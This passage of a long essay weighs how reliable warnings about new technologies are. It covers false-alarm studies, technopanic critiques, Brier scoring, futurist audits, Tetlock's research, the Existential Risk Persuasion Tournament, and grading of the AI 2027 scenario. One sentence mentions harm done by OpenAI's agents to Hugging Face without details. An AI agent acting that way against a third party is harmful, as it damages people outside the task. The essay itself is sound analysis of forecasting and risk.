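The 88 cases are a collection of complaints, so four out of 88 is not the false-alarm rate of precautionary regulation. The collection could contain too many false alarms, because critics were looking for them, or too few, because nobody wrote about the rest. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to examine every such regulation from some period, including undisputed ones, and count how many were unnecessary.

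The researchers judged the cases themselves. They acknowledge that others might classify some differently, and they published the list so that others could repeat the work. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the study but objected to how they decided that a risk was real. He said they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and accepted statistical associations that were disputed as proof of cause. Such criteria can make a harmless substance count as a real risk, which would help explain why they found so few false alarms.

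We also learn little from their "real risk" category about the size of the harm. They put acid rain there because it had damaged certain highly sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitude. But the official American assessment they cite found no known damage to most forests. A warning that acid rain would destroy most of America's forests would have been a false alarm, even though acid rain does real damage.

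The 32 unresolved cases matter even more, because there are eight times as many of them as genuine false alarms. Those two groups and the "real risk" group contain 64 cases in total. If all the unresolved cases turned out to be harmless, 36 of the 64, or 56 per cent, would be false alarms. If they all turned out to be dangerous, the share would be 6 per cent. The study doesn't show where in that range the true share lies.

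Hansen and Tickner are right that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, but showing that something is harmless is very hard. They report that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A rule that requires such evidence will leave many needless fears unresolved for decades.

Some of these cases have become clearer since. In 2024 a review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer. But American regulators have linked some textured breast implants to a rare lymphoma, although most of the original alarm concerned other illnesses.

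A list of regulated hazards also omits many of the weakest public fears, because officials usually need some evidence before they can regulate. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, but the fear led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children. Hansen and Tickner exclude this false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

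We can't count all 11 unregulated alarms as false, because regulators can fail to act on a true warning. One of the 11 concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

### Collections of panics

The second literature is mostly about information technology and the media. Adam Thierer's *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) defines a technopanic as an intense response by the public, politicians and academics to a new medium or technology, especially one that young people use. Thierer adapted the idea from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who in the 1970s described "moral panics", in which the press and respected figures treat some group or event as a threat to society's values.

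Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, reduces such fears to a simple argument. In his example, violent video games make children violent, so letting children play them will lead to more violence, and we should therefore stop them. He replies that the evidence for the first step is in dispute, that other things in a child's life also cause aggression, and that children react differently. He adds that even if some children are at risk, parents have remedies other than a ban. These objections are worth considering for any warning, but each needs its own answer, and a warning can still be correct after all of them have been considered.

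His definition doesn't require the fear to be excessive. To describe excessive fear, he relies on "threat inflation", a term from foreign policy studies for raising more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. So we need that analysis before we can call something a technopanic. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies "technopanic" to AI and quotes the definition without the words about the young. In that form, the definition fits almost any heated debate about a technology, including one about a real danger.

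The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, describes a similar pattern in fears about privacy. Castro (2015), in *The Sky is Not Falling*, divides it into four phases:

1. **Trusting Beginnings**, before the alarm starts.
2. **Rising Panic**, when privacy advocates make frightening claims that spread through the press to the public and politicians.
3. **Deflating Fears**, when people begin to understand and value the product.
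4. **Moving On**, when most people have forgotten the fear.

ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) applies this to products from the Kodak camera of 1888 to commercial drones. ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015) claims that dire warnings about privacy "routinely fail to materialize".

However, people's fears can fade even when they were well founded. In 1890, two years after Kodak's camera appeared, the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis cited instant photography in an article that helped to create American privacy law. People may have stopped worrying partly because the law began to protect them. They may also get used to a real loss of privacy. One of Castro's charts counts articles about privacy and RFID, the radio tags that shops attach to goods. The count can show when journalists lost interest, but not whether anyone used the tags to track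 people.

Google Glass, glasses with a camera, is another doubtful example. ITIF reports that seven in ten consumers said they would not use it because of privacy concerns, and Google had stopped selling it to the public by 2015. ITIF counts this as harm caused by panic. But few people wore the glasses, so nobody found out what would have happened to privacy if millions had. Some privacy warnings did come true. Campaigners had said for years that the American government was collecting ordinary people's phone records in bulk, and Edward Snowden's documents confirmed it in 2013.

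The Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter, reproduces old newspaper articles expressing worry about inventions such as the bicycle, the radio and the Walkman. The articles are good evidence that people have long feared new things and tend to describe their fears in the same phrases. They are weaker evidence that the fears were wrong, because an old warning can sound quaint and still be accurate. For example, early complaints about the motor car sound much like those about the bicycle, but road crashes now kill more than a million people a year.

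The psychologist Amy Orben asks in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) why these fears keep returning and why research so rarely settles them. She describes a cycle with four stages. First, a new technology becomes popular, especially among the young, and people begin to worry about it. Second, politicians ask scientists for answers. Third, the scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory for applying what they learned about radio to television, or about television to smartphones. Fourth, their results arrive too late to guide policy, and the cycle restarts when the public begins to worry about a newer technology.

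Orben's research has found very small average links between technology use and teenagers' well-being. Future, a magazine owned by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that eating potatoes has a link to well-being of nearly the same size. But the cycle Orben describes can occur even when the fears are justified. If research always arrives late, society will be as slow to act on real dangers as to dismiss imaginary ones. Her theory therefore supports critics of alarm less than its name suggests.

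Experiments provide better evidence that some fear comes from novelty. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, which covers four studies with 2,454 participants, reports that people judged an unfamiliar technology more favourably if they read that it dated from before they were born. That bias would produce some false alarms regardless of how dangerous new technologies are. But the preference may be partly sensible, since people have had longer to discover the dangers of an older technology.

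### Choosing cases by their outcome

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people issued 100 warnings and 30 were right. Governments ignored 20 of those 30 for years, and passed rules in response to 10 of the 70 false alarms. Someone collecting correct warnings that were ignored would find 20 cases, while someone collecting false alarms that led to rules would find 10.

| What the collector looks for | Cases found | Share of warnings that were right |
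|---|---|---|
| Warnings ignored until the harm came | 20 | 100% |
| Panics that came to nothing | 70 | 0% |
| Needless regulations | 10 | 0% |
| Every warning | 100 | 30% |

If 70 of the 100 warnings had been right instead of 30, the first collector would still find a record of 100 per cent and the second would still find zero. Only the percentage in the last row of the table would change. These collectors can't learn how often warnings are right by adding more cases, because their choice of what to look for determined the percentage they would find. They can still learn other things, such as why officials delay or how fears spread.

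A fair sample would include warnings without regard to what happened next. Researchers could take every new health warning on the front pages of several newspapers in certain years. They would record what each one predicted, including how much harm and by when, and have people from both camps judge the results without knowing who had issued the warning. They would report unresolved cases separately, and they would note any precautions taken so that they did not mistake a prevented harm for a false alarm. Because this sample would contain only dangers that somebody had warned about, researchers would need a second sample, drawn from harms that occurred, to find out what share of harms people foresee.

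Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closest to this. According to a review in *Resources*, his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* examines 31 public controversies between 1948 and 1971, including thalidomide, DDT, asbestos and medical X-rays, taken from a list that another researcher, Edward Lawless, published in 1977. Using decades of later evidence, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings (58 per cent) were valid and 13 were not. If we treat the 31 as a random sample, the true share of valid warnings could plausibly be from about 40 to 75 per cent.

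Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings more often proved right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agency or a campaign group. They also proved right more often when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of press coverage was unrelated to whether a warning proved right. He admits exceptions, including Rachel Carson, who wrote about DDT as a journalist and a citizen.

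Mazur's verdicts are also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner cite him on mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG, so he seems to have counted both alarms as false, but they class both as real risks. Hansen and colleagues' use of his book also shows how easily a fair sample can become an unfair one. They used it as a source of alleged false alarms, so their collection left out the warnings he had found valid.

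### From observed harm to projected capability

Most of the chemicals and medicines in these reviews were already in use when someone warned about them, so scientists could examine patients, measure exposure and feed the substance to animals. They could still be wrong, as they were about saccharin. Joy warned about machines that nobody had built, so his warning, unlike one about asbestos, could fail because the machines never arrived.

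For this reason, Mazur's 58 per cent is a poor estimate of the chance that a warning like Joy's is right. If there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds the machine, and a 58 per cent chance that it would be dangerous if built, the chance of harm is 29 per cent. The 50 and 58 per cent are both guesses when applied to Joy's warning.

A few cases in the reviews resemble Joy's more closely, because people had to predict harm that had mostly not happened yet. The clearest among the 88 are ozone loss, global warming, swine flu and the corn blight. Hansen and Tickner judged the first two real and the last two false. Molina and Rowland based their ozone forecast on chemistry that others could test in a laboratory, whereas the swine flu forecast relied partly on theories that epidemics return at regular intervals. Four cases are far too few for a success rate, but this contrast suggests that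 a projection is probably more trustworthy when people can check each step before the harm comes. By that standard, the warnings about mirror bacteria are stronger than Joy's account of a robot species.

The reviews' findings about institutions apply to new dangers better than their success rates do. Companies have reason to defend a profitable product whether its danger is old or new, and they often control the evidence. Gee reports that the EU spent only about 3 per cent of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying possible hazards. Such neglect can delay the discovery of a danger such as nanoparticle toxicity, or let a groundless fear persist for years because nobody has funded the studies that would dispel it.

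Waiting for the first few victims is the practice that transfers worst to newer technologies. It worked fairly well for vinyl chloride because a factory that harmed several workers could not harm everyone before regulators stepped in, whereas a self-replicating organism or machine might. Some warnings about AI now resemble the older kind more closely, because investigators can study what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face much as doctors studied those workers. Human extinction will provide no early cases to study, so people who want to test their judgement about it have to forecast smaller events that will happen sooner.

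## Forecasts that were dated and scored

Mazur and Hansen's team had to decide, decades later, what each warning had claimed and whether it had come true. Forecasting researchers avoid much of this after-the-fact judgment by getting people to state a probability and a deadline beforehand. They can then calculate a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecaster.

### The Brier score

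The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score in 1950, for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(probability − outcome)²

Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers "quite likely" by 2020. If we read that as a probability of 2/3, and accept that no breakthrough came, his score is (2/3 − 0)², or about 0.44, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). A sceptic who had said 10 per cent would score 0.01, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question would score 0.25.

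The Brier score rewards people for saying what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance. If she says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she claims to be certain to get attention, she can expect 0.30, which is worse.

Joy's score of 0.44 doesn't show that he was badly calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated person who says "two in three" is wrong one time in three. More forecasts reduce the effect of luck, but slowly. If someone gives ten unrelated events a 10 per cent chance each and is exactly right about the odds, there is still a 35 per cent chance that none of them happens. With 100 such events, the number that happen would usually be between 4 and 16. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, since anyone can get a near-perfect score by predicting things that are almost certain, so forecasters can be compared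 fairly only if they answered the same questions.

### Audits of the futurists

Most famous futurists never gave probabilities, so auditors can only count how many of their predictions came true. For his audit, the software engineer Dan Luu took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people by their success. Several, including Alvin Toffler, made predictions that were mostly too vague to grade. Luu then added some people he remembered as good forecasters.

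| Forecaster | Share correct | How Luu chose him |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Wikipedia's list |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% | Wikipedia's list |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | 10% | Wikipedia's list |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | 50% | From memory |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100%, by his own count of 23 bets | From memory |

Caplan's perfect record shows the weakness of counting correct predictions. He mostly waits for somebody to make an unrealistic claim and then bets against it. That takes good judgement, but someone using this method would almost never predict a big change before it was obvious.

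Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86 per cent of the time. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the claim and reported that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and got 7 per cent. The two counts may not cover the same predictions, and Luu's depends on one person's judgement. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers to grade the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book. They gave the predictions for 2009 mixed grades, and later judged more than half of the predictions for 2019 to be plainly false. Kurzweil's true accuracy is therefore probably well above 7 per cent and well below 86 per cent.

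One of Kurzweil's misses was about life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and would add more than a year every year within ten years. By Luu's figures, the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the worldwide gain came mostly from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil had rounded up the annual gain and then assumed that it would keep growing faster.

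Kurzweil and Kaku mostly predicted benefits, so optimists can have poor forecasting records too, not just people who issue warnings. But Kurzweil's forecasts had also alarmed Joy, and if the machines Kurzweil predicted are late, the dangers Joy feared from them are late too.

### Joy's millionfold computer

Joy expected that by 2030 manufacturers could probably produce large numbers of computers with a million times the power of a PC from 2000. That date is four years away, but we can already measure how much more powerful computers have become. A simple measure is the peak number of single-precision calculations (arithmetic on numbers with about seven significant digits) that a machine can do per second. The table uses manufacturers' figures, which real programs seldom reach.

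| Machine | Calculations per second | Multiple of a PC in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| PC with a 1 GHz Pentium III, 2000 | 4 billion | 1 |
| Desktop PC with Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, 2025 | About 105 trillion | About 26,000 |
| Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, 2025 | About 5.8 quadrillion | About 1.4 million |

Joy's forecast came true about five years early if a rack counts as a machine. Nvidia sells these racks in quantity, and Joy didn't specify the machine's size. However, a rack costs millions of dollars, and Joy got his number from Moore's law, which people usually take to mean more power for the same money. On that reading, a desktop computer should have been about 100,000 times as powerful by 2025. It had reached about a quarter of that, which put it two doublings, or three years, behind.

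Joy was right about computing power, but partly for the wrong reason. He expected molecular electronics to keep progress going, whereas manufacturers kept improving silicon chips and connected many of them together. His forecast of an intelligent robot depended on much more than computing power, so this success supports it only a little.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky now refuses to say when he expects AI to cause a catastrophe, but he used to give dates. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) listed six examples of what he considered overconfidence on Yudkowsky's part. Garfinkel, who studies AI governance and takes the risk from AI very seriously himself, wrote the essay because he thought newcomers to the field were adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom on trust.

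Two of the six examples are forecasts that clearly failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet "no later than 2010", and he expected human extinction to be the default outcome. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

The other examples are matters of judgement. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement discovering some deep insights and writing an AI that could improve itself. He suggested that economic output could then plausibly grow by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and the AI industry's vast data centres suggest that he was closer. Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky had overrated two of his arguments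 for AI risk and had never publicly addressed his mixed record.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. One critic replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that others look better only because they never made a big claim. The critic thought we should rely on Yudkowsky for which ideas to take seriously, but correct for his overconfidence when he gives a number. In later reflections, Garfinkel conceded that he had not supported his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky and that he might drop one example, but he still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic predictions. He answered the critic that being original is different from being well calibrated, and that it matters a great deal whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5 per cent or 99.

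Garfinkel is right about that distinction, and his critic mostly accepts it. The two clear misses resemble Joy's, because both men expected nanotechnology far too soon. But a list compiled to show a person's errors can't measure that person's accuracy.

### Doomsters and boomsters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. From the mid-1980s until the early 2000s, he asked 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, such as whether a country's economy would grow faster, grow more slowly or continue as before. He collected more than 80,000 forecasts and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*.

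The experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. Events they had called impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen.

Tetlock sorted the experts in several ways, including into "doomsters", who expected shortages, environmental damage and economic decline, and "boomsters", who expected human ingenuity to overcome such limits. Being an optimist or a pessimist made almost no difference to accuracy, and neither did being on the left or the right. Accuracy depended instead on how the experts thought. The better forecasters, whom he called foxes, drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily. The worse ones, the hedgehogs, explained everything with one big idea, and they did especially badly on long-range questions about their own subject. Luu, who looked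 at quite different people, also found that reliance on a few big ideas went with poor predictions.

So a critic can't dismiss a warning just because pessimists make poor forecasters. But Tetlock did find that the better-known experts were more overconfident, which is a reason to distrust confident people whom the media quote often, whether they are warning or reassuring.

Philip Tetlock's questions mostly concerned politics and economics over a few years, and none concerned human extinction. In later tournaments with thousands of volunteers, he identified "superforecasters", who did consistently well on questions that usually resolved within about a year. The next step was to ask them about human extinction.

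### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock helped to organise that tournament in 2022, although he, Karger and Atanasov had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term proxies for long-term events are hard to find.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock cofounded, ran the tournament from June to October. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' arguments. The organisers paid people for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. Because no one could be paid for correctly forecasting human extinction, they also rewarded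 people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives median estimates for the period to 2100, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
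|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts' figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects. Even the AI specialists disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk of extinction from AI at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

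Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in months of discussion. People who gave a high estimate for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their estimates reflected a general outlook as well as evidence about each technology.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions. Effective altruists have long taken existential risk seriously, and about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

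The wording of the question may matter even more. When the organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction as "one in so many", the answers were about a million times lower than when they asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute thought that the participants, who were used to probabilities or had already considered the subject, would be less affected by the wording, but nobody had tested how much less.

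### What the first answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including questions on four AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
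| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the Olympiad question is treated as a simple yes or no, their forecast of 2.3 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1, and the other group's 8.6 per cent gets 0.84. Yudkowsky did better. In a public exchange a few months before the tournament, he gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, which would score 0.71 or less. He also thought a gold medal unlikely, but a list like Garfinkel's would leave out this forecast.

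These four questions are far from independent tests, because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models affected them all. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. As in Tetlock's earlier study, individuals were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the trend, partly because most of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

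The organisers had hoped that people with good short-term records would agree about extinction. They found that the more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of its likelihood. The correlations were close to zero for every danger, and none was statistically significant. Judging by these results, how well someone predicted AI benchmarks does not indicate whether they are right about extinction.

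More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) exists. The experts gave that a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.

### AI 2027 and other recent forecasts

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which companies automate AI research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone a few years later.

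Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster. In 2021 he had described the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* joked that he "got it all right" before listing the exceptions. American restrictions on chip exports to China came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he had predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years before he expected, but the harm he predicted, a rise in AI propaganda, did not appear on time. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article, also co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so his praise is not fully independent.

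*AI 2027* is a scenario, and the more detail a scenario contains, the less likely it is that all of it will happen. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team accepted this trade-off to offer specific hypotheses. He also said the overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. It was therefore a serious forecast for at least one of them, but it can't be given a Brier score because it doesn't assign probabilities to events.

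In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland (2026) compared the speed of real AI progress with the speed predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario had a number rising from 10 to 20 in a year and it actually rose to 15, progress would be at roughly half the predicted pace. Across the numerical predictions, AI moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace in 2025.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
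|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The software score had started at 72 per cent, so the actual gain was a fifth of the predicted one. Flawed checks may explain some of the shortfall. OpenAI audited the test in February 2026 and found that it rejected correct solutions to many of the problems that models usually failed.

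The overall figure also depends on Lifland's choices. He averaged the categories, such as revenue and computing power, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was on schedule when measured against the path the team had intended, but at 66 per cent of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error. One of the graders said in a discussion at Second Thoughts that they had marked down AI's contribution to research mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start. He added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the story. The team's later assessment put the overall pace nearer to 75 per cent.

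At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, something due in two years takes about three. Lifland calculated that, at that pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if the growth of computing power and staff slows. For such an extreme forecast, 65 per cent is a respectable first-year result, though the team graded its own work. The grades cover technology and money, not whether the AI systems would turn against people. A reader of Lifland's post pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is safely aligned until something goes badly wrong.

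Forecasters in one survey also overestimated benchmark progress in 2025. They expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the result was 81 per cent. But they expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advised against reading much into the benchmark overestimates. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, so how a forecaster's benchmark predictions turn out gives some evidence about his timeline.

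Enthusiasts did worse. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades statements by named people, gives a rating of mostly false to Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of that year an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar reward. None did, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.36.

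Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent surveys seem to have underestimated AI progress, as experts did in 2022. In 2026 the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This judgement is interim, because many of the forecasts have not reached their deadlines. The boldest forecasters, by contrast, have predicted faster progress than has occurred.

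### From capability to harm to extinction

All of the successful AI forecasts so far have been about capabilities, such as a test score or a medal. A forecast of harm also depends on predicting what people will do with the capability and how others will respond. The arrival of the capability makes the harm more likely, but it doesn't show whether that further prediction was right. Kokotajlo got this part wrong in his forecast about propaganda, as did Hinton in his about radiologists.

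Forecasts of harm can still be tested well if forecasters define the harm well. Martin Rees's bet on a biological disaster specified a date and a number of casualties, but not how to establish the cause.

The step from ordinary harm to extinction is larger. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers estimating the risk by counting deaths from AI and extending the trend, as researchers have done with terrorist attacks. There are too few deaths to show a trend, and they involve present systems, not the future ones that people fear. The method would probably produce a very low estimate, but this would be weak evidence about the danger from future systems.

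Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of small impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They object to governments restricting AI based on these forecasts, but not to people making them.

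Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether she exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. One always states the true probability. The other does too, except that she says 1 per cent whenever the true figure is lower, so she would call a one-in-a-million danger a one-in-a-hundred danger.

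The two forecasters differ on only 1 question in 100, and by less than one percentage point. Because the Brier score squares errors, the exaggerator's score is worse by only about 0.0000003 when averaged over all the questions, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. We would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of telling the two apart. With the logarithmic score, which penalises people more heavily for giving a low probability to something that happens, we would still need about a hundred million.

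The calculation is correct, but it depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose we asked the exaggerator only about one-in-a-million dangers, and she gave 1,000 unrelated ones a 1 per cent chance each. If her figures were right, we would expect about ten to happen, and the chance of none happening would be about 1 in 23,000. Almost certainly none would happen, which would expose her exaggeration. Tournaments could include such questions, but skill at judging rare accidents or storms might not carry over to AI, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection.

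The 2025 results support that objection, since accuracy on near-term questions was not associated with any particular view of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that if any of the tournament's estimates had to be used, they preferred the superforecasters' lower ones, because earlier research had found that experts forecast worse. The results weaken that argument, because in this tournament the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters did worse on the four AI benchmarks.

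Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She pointed out that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and said that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Readers will interpret such words very differently, and a number at least makes the disagreement visible.

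She also thinks that changes in a forecast are informative. On 15 December 2021 Metaculus gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45 per cent on 28 January 2022 and 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of how probabilities can help, but wars have many precedents and the outcome was soon known, so it doesn't show that a 3 per cent estimate of extinction is closer to the truth than 0.38 per cent.

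Hickman's best argument is that forecasting can identify the events that should come before a catastrophe, so that people with different estimates know what would change their minds. Her former employer, the Forecasting Research Institute, had tried this with 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their views the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one point. The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery in that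 time.
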